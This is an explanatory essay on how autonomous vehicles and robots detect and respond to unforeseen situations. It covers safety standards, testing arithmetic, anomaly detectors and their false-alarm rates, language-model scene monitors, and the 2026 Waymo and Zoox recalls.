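# How autonomous systems should behave when they cannot tell what is going on

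## Why some situations cannot be foreseen, and what resilience means

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for long periods without a human operator, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery robot, an unmanned ship or a spacecraft. Engineers prepare it for a range of conditions by writing rules, training parts of it on recorded data, or both. Eventually it meets a novel situation, one that its designers did not foresee and its training data did not cover. Control engineering, machine learning and safety standards all address how it should behave then, as does resilience engineering, the study of how systems keep working through disturbances.

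Television footage from Japan in 2011 shows motorists making U-turns and driving away as a tsunami wave comes into view. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) opens its argument with a frame of this footage. The drivers in front saw the water, but some of those behind probably did not, and turned because they had heard a siren or a broadcast, or because the cars ahead were turning. A driverless car in the same queue would keep track of lanes, speed limits, traffic lights and other vehicles, and it might well register a clear lane and a legal speed until the water arrived. What should a machine do when its model of the situation no longer holds?

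### Why no list of situations is complete

Marron and colleagues, a group from the Weizmann Institute and IBM, give five reasons why foresight is limited. People will invent new objects and machines after the system ships, and its owners may never install the updates that describe them. Developers leave out some unlikely events on purpose to save time and money, and rely on something else, such as a helpful bystander, to cover the gap. A successful product spreads to parts of the world its developers do not know. Rich environments contain too many actors and variables for any testing or verification tool to work through all the combinations. Finally, attackers deliberately look for situations nobody prepared for.

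More money would shrink the gap that developers leave on purpose, but it would not help them anticipate objects that do not exist yet. The number of possible combinations would be a problem even if nobody invented anything new, because twenty yes-or-no features of a street scene already give more than a million different scenes, and thirty give more than a billion.

The same paper formally defines an object, event or state as unexpected for a given system if the system has no representation of the concept it belongs to, or has one but cannot match the thing to it while running. A tsunami is unexpected in the first way for a car whose software has no representation of a flood wave. A pedestrian is unexpected in the second way if the software has a class for people but fails to put this person in it. An outside observer can easily apply the definition, but the system often cannot, because it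 may be unable to distinguish a wrong match from a right one. As a partial remedy, Marron and colleagues suggest letting software record a thing by its properties before identifying its class. Software that can store only members of known classes will either misclassify a strange object or drop it, while software that can store "something that crawls, at this location" can keep a record of a snake it has not identified.

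Machine-learning engineers use a narrower term, out-of-distribution, for an input unlike the data on which they trained a component. The two ideas overlap but are not the same. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, illustrates the difference in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. Any decent training set contains all three. If the pole stands in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole up, the car should stay put until the worker flips the sign to "slow". The combination may be new even though each object in it is familiar. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a 2023 survey of such problems, notes that a case can also be rare, and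 absent from development, without being difficult.

### The operational design domain and the unknown hazard

Developers can considerably reduce the number of situations a system must handle by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, places) in which they intend the system to work. One robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of a single city, below a certain speed, without snow. Developers still can't list every situation that could arise within the domain. For example, a worker can hold up a stop sign on a mapped street in fine weather.

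With older machines, a person is responsible for staying within the conditions the machine was designed for. Aircraft designers, for example, can assume that the pilot will stay out of extreme weather. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that a driverless vehicle has to enforce its own limits. It should refuse to start a trip outside the conditions it was designed for, and it needs an acceptable response when torrential rain takes it outside them on a day with a sunny forecast. Koopman and Widen think a limit that nobody knew about is much harder for a vehicle to recognise than a specified one such as rain. If the training pictures contain too few people in yellow clothing, a vehicle may fail to recognise a worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. Koopman's own team found this fault in an early perception system; its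 developers had apparently not trained it in rain or near construction zones.

The car industry's main standard for such cases is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards from a vehicle in which nothing has broken, at every level of automation from driver assistance upwards. Its older companion, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, where a part breaks or software departs from its design. The hazards in ISO 21448 come from a "functional insufficiency", meaning that either the specification has a gap or the sensors and algorithms are not good enough for the task. The insufficiency is harmless until a triggering condition on the road exposes it. The standard's 2021 draft gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out, and adds that developers may or may not know of such a gap at a given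 time.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know of the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. Developers concentrate on the two hazardous areas. They assess known hazardous scenarios (Area 2) case by case and reduce the risk. They cannot do this for unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3), so they must show by statistics-based testing that the remaining risk is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the areas represent the number of scenarios, not the amount of risk. A developer could move a thousand scenarios out of Area 3 and still leave one there that causes a fatal crash.

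The literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found that the standard suggests sixteen methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no metric for the number or probability of the hazardous scenarios in Area 3. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that nobody can anticipate all the rare cases a neural network will meet, yet the standard requires developers to determine what those cases add to the risk. The standard does not cover cyber attacks, the last of Marron's five reasons.

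ISO 21448 allows for improvement after release, but it assumes that developers can reduce the risk to a reasonable level before the first car goes on sale. Koopman and Widen doubt that this is always possible, based on an argument about counting.

### The heavy tail

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical cases in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and asked what the situation would be in each after a billion miles of testing.

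| | Few kinds of surprise | Very many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises of any kind, before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds met in 1 billion test miles | all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises once engineers have fixed every kind they met | with luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |

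At first, nobody could tell the two worlds apart by their failure rates, because a billion test miles produce a thousand surprises in each. In the world with few kinds of surprise, those thousand are the same hundred problems repeated. In the other, almost every surprise is new, and the engineers fix about a thousand of the hundred thousand problems.

The arithmetic generalises. Let there be $N$ kinds of surprise, each turning up at random once every $m$ miles on average. The chance that a given kind stays hidden through $T$ test miles is $e^{-T/m}$. If engineers fix everything they see, perfectly, the rate of surprises per mile that remains is

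$$\frac{N}{m}\,e^{-T/m}.$$

When $m$ is 100 billion and $T$ is one billion, the last factor is 0.99, which gives the figure of 1.01 million. Halving the failure rate would take about 69 billion test miles. Koopman estimates that one billion miles is roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world, so 69 billion miles would be about 1,700 round trips.

Real roads presumably present both common and rare surprises. Testing eliminates the common ones first, so the failure rate falls quickly. It then levels off because the rare kinds, though each is negligible alone, together still cause failures. Statisticians call a distribution with so much weight in its rare events heavy-tailed.

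Koopman made up the numbers for illustration, and the result depends on the real shape of the tail, which he does not measure in the talk. His slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The calculation also assumes that a fix for one kind of situation does not help with the others, which is not quite true of learned components. For example, training on more pictures of people in yellow raincoats should also help a system recognise people in yellow overalls. Koopman concedes in his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situation will help.

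But fixes can also do less than the calculation assumes. In his later essay, Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report on a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, though he admits that this is speculation. In that approach, developers train one system to go from sensor data to driving, and they have trouble finding the data that will remove a bad habit. By then he believed that companies had spent tens of billions of dollars learning that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. He writes that the practical question was always whether they can catch enough.

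Generalisation probably puts the floor lower than the table suggests. We can't tell from this argument how much lower, but with a floor of any height, some vehicles will meet things their makers never saw. Koopman concluded in 2018 that a vehicle needs some way to detect that it is encountering a surprise. An anomaly detector does this by scoring how unusual the present input is. The case for having one holds even if the tail turns out to be fairly light.

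### Robust and still brittle

Engineers use the word "resilient" loosely for systems that cope with trouble. In *Four concepts for resilience*, Woods (2015) called the idea of resilience "hyper-popular" and sorted its uses into four senses. A fleet of driverless taxis can illustrate each one.

- **Rebound** is the return to normal working after a disruption. Taxis stall in a power cut, and the operator has them running again by evening.
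- **Robustness** is the ability to withstand disturbances the designers knew about. The taxis keep driving well in the rain and glare for which their makers tested them.
- **Graceful extensibility** is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes the system past its limits. A taxi meets something its makers never tested and still does something acceptable.
- **Sustained adaptability** is the capacity to go on adapting over years and through several generations of the system, as streets, laws and vehicles change.

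Definitions of resilience differ. *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (Alexis, 2020) treats robustness as one of three components of resilience, along with redundancy and resourcefulness, and extends robustness to crises "in unpredictable situations". *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (Hollnagel, 2009) calls a system resilient if it adjusts its functioning before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep performing as required. These definitions are reasonable, but they blur the distinction that matters most for novel situations. Psych Safety's *Resilience is a Verb*, a summary of a later essay by Woods, makes that distinction clearly. Robustness is maintaining performance under disturbances the design allowed for, while resilience is continuing to act acceptably, or recovering, under disturbances it did not allow for.

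More of one kind of resilience can mean less of another. *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, from the Energy Academic Group at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of power poles. Composite poles are more robust than wooden ones, but they cost more and make it harder to rebound.

Koopman and Widen recount a crash involving a system that was certainly brittle, though it may also have been robust. A robotaxi was following a long bus with a joint in the middle. Its tracking software followed the front half of the bus and disregarded the back half, which the sensors had detected, and the robotaxi drove into the back half. This way of tracking would work behind a rigid bus, because the two halves move together. The software could follow rigid buses through heavy traffic and sensor noise, and every mile would count as evidence of robustness. But when a jointed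 bus bent, the software failed completely, with no intermediate response before the collision. A system with graceful extensibility could have braked because a large detected object did not fit the tracked one, even if it could not recognise a jointed bus.

### Notice, respond, recover

Marron and colleagues think designers can prepare for surprises even though they are bound to come, because people manage it, though not always well, and courts expect it of them. When an unforeseen event has hurt someone, a judge considers what a reasonable person would have done. The group collected design principles from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a workshop for students. They report no tests of these principles, so the principles are best treated as a list of options.

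Some resilience measures are rules of conduct general enough to apply in different settings. One such rule is "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions specify what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means for a given machine, such as a lower speed on a highway or an immediate stop on a factory floor. A factory vehicle that finds its path blocked can also compare the object with pictures on the internet, prod it gently and discover that it is an empty cardboard box. A machine can monitor its own history to avoid repeating a failed action, look further ahead with a high-mounted camera or a quick simulation, and have alternative ways to finish the job. If its designers make a taxi responsible for the passenger's safety as well as for reaching the destination, a taxi that cannot complete the trip might take the passenger to a train station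 or call another cab.

Other principles concern knowledge. The machine should have a record of its own sensors and motors and check that they work. It should also have some general facts about the world, for example that people start moving on their own but boxes on the floor do not. While operating, it should collect warnings and forecasts, learn from what it encounters, and share what it learns with other machines.

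The longest group treats the machine as one member of a society. It can copy others, as the drivers at the back of the Japanese queue did. It can ask for help and accept help it did not ask for. Even a printed sticker that identifies a stranded robot to passers-by is a way of doing this. It can also announce its plans, share records of hazards, and negotiate over constraints that turn out to be flexible. Designers should settle in advance who is responsible for what. Before release, they can also try to foresee more situations, for instance by imagining how a car meant for a quiet suburb would behave in a medieval alley full of tourists.

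These principles can conflict. In the tsunami, a driver who slows down because he cannot understand what is happening may drown. "When sensing danger, get away" is the better rule, but to follow it he must recognise the wave as a danger and know which way is out. Copying others can also be a mistake. Koopman and Widen suggest that robotaxis should avoid a road where another robotaxi is already stuck, whereas a robotaxi that copied the others would join the queue. Choosing between the principles takes some understanding of the situation, but the machine understands little of it.

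In *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, an article on unmanned ships, Gorman and Payne (2019) divide resilience into prevention, response and recovery. Prevention depends largely on foresight. When it fails to stop a surprise, the machine must notice that something is wrong before it can respond. Koopman describes human drivers in much the same order. They sense that something is not right, reduce their exposure to gain time, and then find a way to cope. Time matters because, as Gorman and Payne observe, it determines how much knowledge, preparation, material and energy will be enough.

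The responses differ in how much of the situation the machine has to understand. Stopping requires the least. It is the simplest fallback, meaning behaviour that replaces normal operation when the system judges that it cannot continue. Stopping works if standing still is a safe state, a condition in which the machine can remain for some time at acceptable risk. For road vehicles, this is called the minimal risk condition. Handing over to a backup controller requires more understanding, because that controller must still be able to reach a safe state from wherever the machine is. A machine that steers back towards familiar conditions needs to know which direction they lie in. Asking a person for help shifts much of the understanding to them, but the machine still has to recognise that it needs help and show them what they need to see. Working out what has changed requires a model rich enough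 to contain the right explanation. Learning a new way to act requires the most understanding, because the machine has to find out what its actions now do, and some of the trials may cause damage.

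## Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

Something has to trigger these responses, usually an anomaly detector. The detector scores the current input and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Other software then decides what the vehicle should do.

### From a score to an alarm

One common way to get a score is to train an autoencoder, a neural network that has to copy its input to its output through a narrow middle layer. The middle layer holds far fewer numbers than the image does, so the network cannot simply pass the image through. It has to pick up regularities in the training pictures, such as the straight edges of corridors, and rebuild each image from those. An autoencoder that has seen only corridors will rebuild a new corridor well and a forest badly. If $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the camera image and $\hat{x}_i$ its brightness in the copy, the score is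 the reconstruction error

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

Disagreement between networks can also serve as a score for how unfamiliar an input is. Developers train an ensemble, a group of networks that do the same task but start from different random settings or learn from different samples of the data. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, where their answers tend to differ more. Dropout avoids the need to train several networks. It runs a single network several times, with a random selection of its units switched off each time, and compares the results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) used both techniques in a simulation to detect pedestrians unlike those in the training data and steer around them more cautiously.

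A further option is to measure distance in feature space. Inside a trained network each image becomes a list of numbers, its features, and similar images have similar lists. Developers record the features of many ordinary images and work out their average $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which captures how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. A new image with features $z$ then gets the score

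$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)},$$

known as the Mahalanobis distance. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more where ordinary images hardly vary. A dim picture may score low because ordinary pictures are sometimes dim, while a steeply tilted horizon scores high.

Developers set the threshold by running the detector on ordinary data and picking a value so that only a small share of the scores, such as 5%, are above it. This requires no examples of novel situations, and it fixes the rate of false alarms as long as ordinary conditions stay the same. It does not show how many novel situations will score above the threshold, and developers can measure that only on novel situations that somebody has already thought of.

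Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, put an autoencoder on a camera-guided robot. In familiar types of surroundings, a deep neural network guides the robot, which travels 50% faster than under a safe baseline policy. When the autoencoder classifies an image as novel, the robot switches from the network to the safe policy. They preferred an autoencoder because ensembles and dropout may estimate uncertainty badly for inputs very different from the training data, where several networks can give the same wrong answer.

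A false alarm only slows this robot down, so a stretch that takes 10 seconds at the network's speed takes 15 at the baseline's. While it drives cautiously, it can also collect training images, so unfamiliar places gradually become familiar. Richter and Roy conclude that such a robot can go into any environment without concern about whether its training was appropriate. This is true only if the detector catches the cases that matter and the baseline is safe wherever the robot ends up. A slow indoor robot comes much closer to meeting the second condition than a car on a freeway.

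### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 camera frame in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 99% of novel frames but also raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. A million frames then contain 100 novel ones, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 frames produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1 in 100, are real.

In general, if $p$ is the share of frames that are novel, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate on ordinary frames, then

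$$P(\text{novel}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}.$$

When the fraction of novel frames $p$ is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false-alarm rate $f$. Even if a detector caught every novel frame, only about 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms to 1 in 10,000 frames would make roughly half the alarms real, but the simplest way to do that is to raise the threshold, which makes the detector miss more novel frames.

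A vehicle that checks two frames a second would get a false alarm every 50 seconds on average, and a novel frame about every 83 minutes. If it stopped at every alarm, it would hardly get anywhere, and the stops would be dangerous. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, TechCrunch found from workplace-safety data that test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, suffered dozens of injuries in a year. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Those stops may not have come from an anomaly detector, but sudden stops can injure people whatever triggers them.

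The response therefore has to depend on how reliable the alarm is. If 1 alarm in 100 is real, a response is worth making only when the harm it prevents in that one case exceeds the harm and disruption of making it about a hundred times. Easing off the accelerator could well be justified on this basis, but an emergency stop in the fast lane almost certainly isn't, unless other evidence supports the alarm.

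Developers can also require an alarm to persist, for example by having the vehicle react only to three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be $0.01^3$, or one in a million. A novel object that stayed in view would set off all three with a probability of $0.99^3$, about 97%. If one in 10,000 three-frame runs shows something novel, about 97 out of 98 of these triple alarms would now be real.

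In practice, consecutive frames look alike, and a low sun that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another half a second later. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame, three in a row turn up in 0.81% of ordinary runs, and still only about 1 alarm in 85 is real. Requiring three alarms in a row therefore filters out flicker but not steady mistakes. It also delays the response by a full second, during which a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers 29 metres. Comparing different sensors, such as the camera and the lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), can help more than waiting, because the same glare is less likely to affect both.

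### Familiar objects with an unfamiliar meaning

Everything so far concerns images that look unusual, but a situation can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar things in an odd way. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls these cases semantic anomalies. In one, a Tesla followed a truck carrying traffic lights. The car showed its driver a stream of traffic lights passing through it, and its driver-assistance system disengaged. Other Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Koopman's construction worker holding up a stop sign is another example. The object detector makes no mistake in such a case, since there is a traffic light on the truck, and the error arises when the rest of the system obeys it.

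People understand these scenes easily, so Elhafsi and colleagues tried a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing. Their monitor takes a camera image twice a second, and an object detector turns it into a list of short descriptions, such as a traffic light on a truck. The monitor then uses the list to prompt the language model to go through the objects one by one and judge whether any could confuse a driverless car. The team used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

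One study tested a monitor for unfamiliar situations in a driving simulator on 69 hand-built scenes. Twenty contained ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. The others had a stop sign on a billboard, a truck carrying a traffic light, or something absurd in the next lane, such as an elephant or an aeroplane. The simulated car stopped in unsafe places, including the middle of junctions and the freeway, when the signs and lights misled it.

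For comparison, they ran two conventional monitors on the same scenes. One was based on Mahalanobis distance, and the other, SCOD, estimates how unsure the object detector is of its output. They then tested all the monitors on a different task, finding the object detector's plain mistakes in ordinary scenes.

| | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms | Object-detector errors caught | False alarms |
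|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |

The 92% detection rate needs careful reading because Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while it was in view, but counted false alarms frame by frame. Under that rule, a monitor that fired at random on 22% of frames would also catch about 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. Chance does not explain the whole result, because the Mahalanobis detector was scored the same way and had nearly the same false-alarm rate, yet caught only about half as many anomalies. The best evidence for the language model is a rerun in which the simulator gave it perfect descriptions of each scene. It caught every anomaly, with false alarms on 8% of frames.

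Most of the errors therefore came from the object detector, which had, for instance, labeled an ordinary stop sign as a picture on a billboard. But even 8% is far too many for a car that reacts to every alarm. At two frames a second, that is nearly ten false alarms a minute, and unusual objects such as elephants are much rarer in ordinary traffic than they were in the test.

The right-hand half of the table shows that the language model was almost useless for finding the object detector's mistakes, because it relied on the detector's descriptions and could not check them. SCOD was good at finding these mistakes but poor at recognizing scenes with strange meanings. A vehicle probably needs both kinds of monitor, although each adds its own false alarms.

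In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm put coloured blocks into bowls. Elhafsi and colleagues added either a confusing object, which resembled the blocks or bowls (such as a spatula with a square purple head), or a harmless one, which resembled neither. The language model flagged 86% of the confusing objects and 16% of the harmless ones, close to what people did. An autoencoder flagged 51% and 24%. But neither predicted well when the arm would fail. The arm failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object on the table, sometimes by reaching repeatedly for an empty spot, and checking for confusing objects would not predict those failures.

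The arm's failures illustrate a point that several of the same researchers had made a year earlier. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues that roboticists should judge unfamiliar data by its effect on the whole robot's competence, not only on one learned component. An odd cloud formation may be unlike anything in the training set and make no difference to where a car should drive. The traffic light on the truck is ordinary data, but it makes the car halt on the freeway. On this view, an alarm should mean that the system may fail, which is more useful to know than that the image is rare. Such an alarm is also harder to build, because developers need to know the system's weaknesses to predict its failures, and they are trying to guard against weaknesses they don't know about.

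Later work has sought speed as well as accuracy, since a language model may take longer to reason about a scene than a car has to react. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) tested a fast detector on the same false stop signs and lights carried on trucks. The detector compared a numerical summary of each new scene with summaries of ordinary ones. When the summaries were made from raw object descriptions, it was no more accurate than GPT-4V, a model that takes images directly and reasons step by step. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) returned to the question with language models as the detectors. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and a monitor that works directly from images is no longer affected by the mistakes of a separate object detector. The 2023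 figures probably understate what such a monitor can do now, but the base-rate problem still applies to it.

### Whether a detector can learn novelty at all

Learning theorists ask whether any training method could be reliable here. They usually use a definition called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A task is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error, whichever permitted distribution the examples come from.

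Novelty poses a problem for this definition because the training set contains only familiar things. A developer might train a detector on a million pictures of dry roads. The car might later encounter snow, which looks nothing like them, or wet roads, which look very much like them. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same detector. A loose boundary would treat wet roads as familiar, while a tight one would cause needless false alarms on dry roads if the car only ever encounters snow. If a novel input can look exactly like a familiar one, no boundary can separate them.

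In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) identify a condition that must hold for out-of-distribution detection to be learnable, and use it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings. More data of the same kind would not help in those settings. They add that some of the assumptions behind these theorems may not hold in practice, and they offer theoretical support for some representative existing methods.

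Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that some of the negative results depend on using the usual, uniform version of PAC learning, which requires one sample size that is enough for every permitted case. If the required sample size may differ from case to case, several tasks that were unlearnable become learnable, and the paper gives algorithms for them. Under this weaker guarantee, engineers may not know which case they are in, and so may not know when they have collected enough data.

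Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that detection works reasonably well in practice, but the theorems rule out a general guarantee. Any guarantee that a detector will catch unfamiliar situations depends on an assumption about how they will differ from familiar ones, and that assumption may be wrong.

### Confident and wrong

When a system misreads its surroundings and no alarm goes off, it carries on as normal instead of starting a fallback. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had several such cases on American freeways in 2026. It described the early ones in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. On 11 April, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes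 under construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure.

Waymo restricted its freeway driving after both groups of incidents, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. In the filing, it said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition would fix the first problem, but the second could happen even if the software had correctly identified the construction zone.

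Waymo published no confidence scores for these incidents, so outsiders can judge whether the cars noticed that the situation was unfamiliar only from their driving, and the cars entered the zones at speed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* repeats the account that one passenger, Elliot Slade, gave CBS San Francisco of his ride in May. He said the car "sped up" despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance.

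Construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and Waymo's engineers certainly knew about them. In the terms of Marron and colleagues, the software had the concept of a construction zone but could not match the scene in front of it to that concept. This kind of failure is probably more common than one involving a tsunami.

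Waymo's remedy included better recognition of construction zones and a change in priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they *might* be in such a zone. As in the base-rate example, a mild response makes it reasonable to act on a doubtful alarm. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote staff could help more if a car entered a construction zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

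On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV said the November incidents followed both an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective action after May. The ban stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

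Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets but continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

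The Highway Patrol incident was a clear semantic anomaly. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he moved to California, but when he encountered one, he slowed down and stayed behind. A police car, flashing lights and a gap in the next lane are all familiar to a robotaxi, but the weaving means it must not enter the gap.

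On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand account of the filings on a car-enthusiast site, reports that each recall covers 4,488 vehicles and that eleven closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 9 November. The June filing listed thirteen between 11 April and 18 May. We can't tell from these counts whether the June software reduced the rate of incidents, because we don't know how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

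The recall over manually directed junctions followed a crash on 8 May. By the same account, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view of him. An anomaly detector that scores one frame at a time could not have helped, because an image of a clear junction looks ordinary. The car needed to remember the officer's instruction after losing sight of him.

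Two other recalls from 2026 concern water and smoke. Their filings show failures at different points between noticing a hazard and responding to it.

| What the vehicle met | Vehicles recalled | What it did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway construction zones (Waymo, April and May) | 3,871 | Drove in at speed | Better recognition; slows if it may be in a zone |
| Flooded road (Waymo, April) | 3,791 | Detected the water, slowed, drove on | Interim limits on where and when cars operate |
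| Heavy smoke at a fire (Zoox, June) | 105 | Entered the scene, then braked hard | Software update in July |
| Closed freeway lanes (Waymo, October and November) | 4,488 | Entered and kept driving | Freeway rides suspended; software still to come |
| Officer directing traffic (Waymo, May) | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of the officer | Software update, complete on 6 November |

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's flooded car was travelling empty on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit when it detected water that it might not be able to cross, and it continued at reduced speed. It should have stopped before the water, although slowing down when in doubt is a sensible general rule. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, a precaution that depends on weather forecasts. A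 month later the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, as SFist (2026) reported.

On 20 June, an empty self-driving Zoox car came upon smoke so thick that it hid a fire scene, which nobody had marked off with cones. The car drove in before noticing the problem, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. An employee guided it remotely as it reversed, and the firefighters put out cones. Zoox wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that it had found no other event of this kind. But a week before the recall became public, the top US car-safety official had spoken of a wider problem, a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect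 smoke* (2026).

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than this list suggests. Engadget cites a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, that Waymo's cars had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers over a year. Waymo itself reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries. In June the company said its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a driver. Its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars there, but the Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, calculated from federal data that the rate per million miles is falling. Some critics want more testing before they accept the safety claims.

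The record and the DMV's order are compatible because a crash rate averages over all the miles a fleet drives, and nearly all of those miles are ordinary. The freeway entries caused no collisions, so the crash rate does not include them, however close the cars came to workers. To judge the risk to road crews, a regulator would need to know what share of construction zones the cars wrongly enter and how close they come to workers when they do.

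## Stopping as the default for road vehicles

When a driverless car detects that it cannot go on normally, it usually stops. The industry's terms for this come from J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation. J3016 calls for a fallback when a failure affects the automated system's driving or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. A person then takes over the driving, or either the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

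Levels 3 and 4 differ in who is responsible for reaching the minimal risk condition. At level 3 the system drives, but a person in the driver's seat has to be ready to take over on request. If the person does not respond, the system may try to stop safely, but under J3016 it is not expected to succeed reliably. At level 4 the system has to reach the minimal risk condition itself, since there may be no one on board who can drive. Driverless robotaxis are level 4.

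J3016 does not specify where the vehicle should stop, because that depends on what has failed and on the road. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately.

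Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, criticised this openness in a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. He argued that if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach in the circumstances, any system that can brake will always reach it. A level 3 system that stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond would then qualify as level 4, and level 3 would disappear as a separate category.

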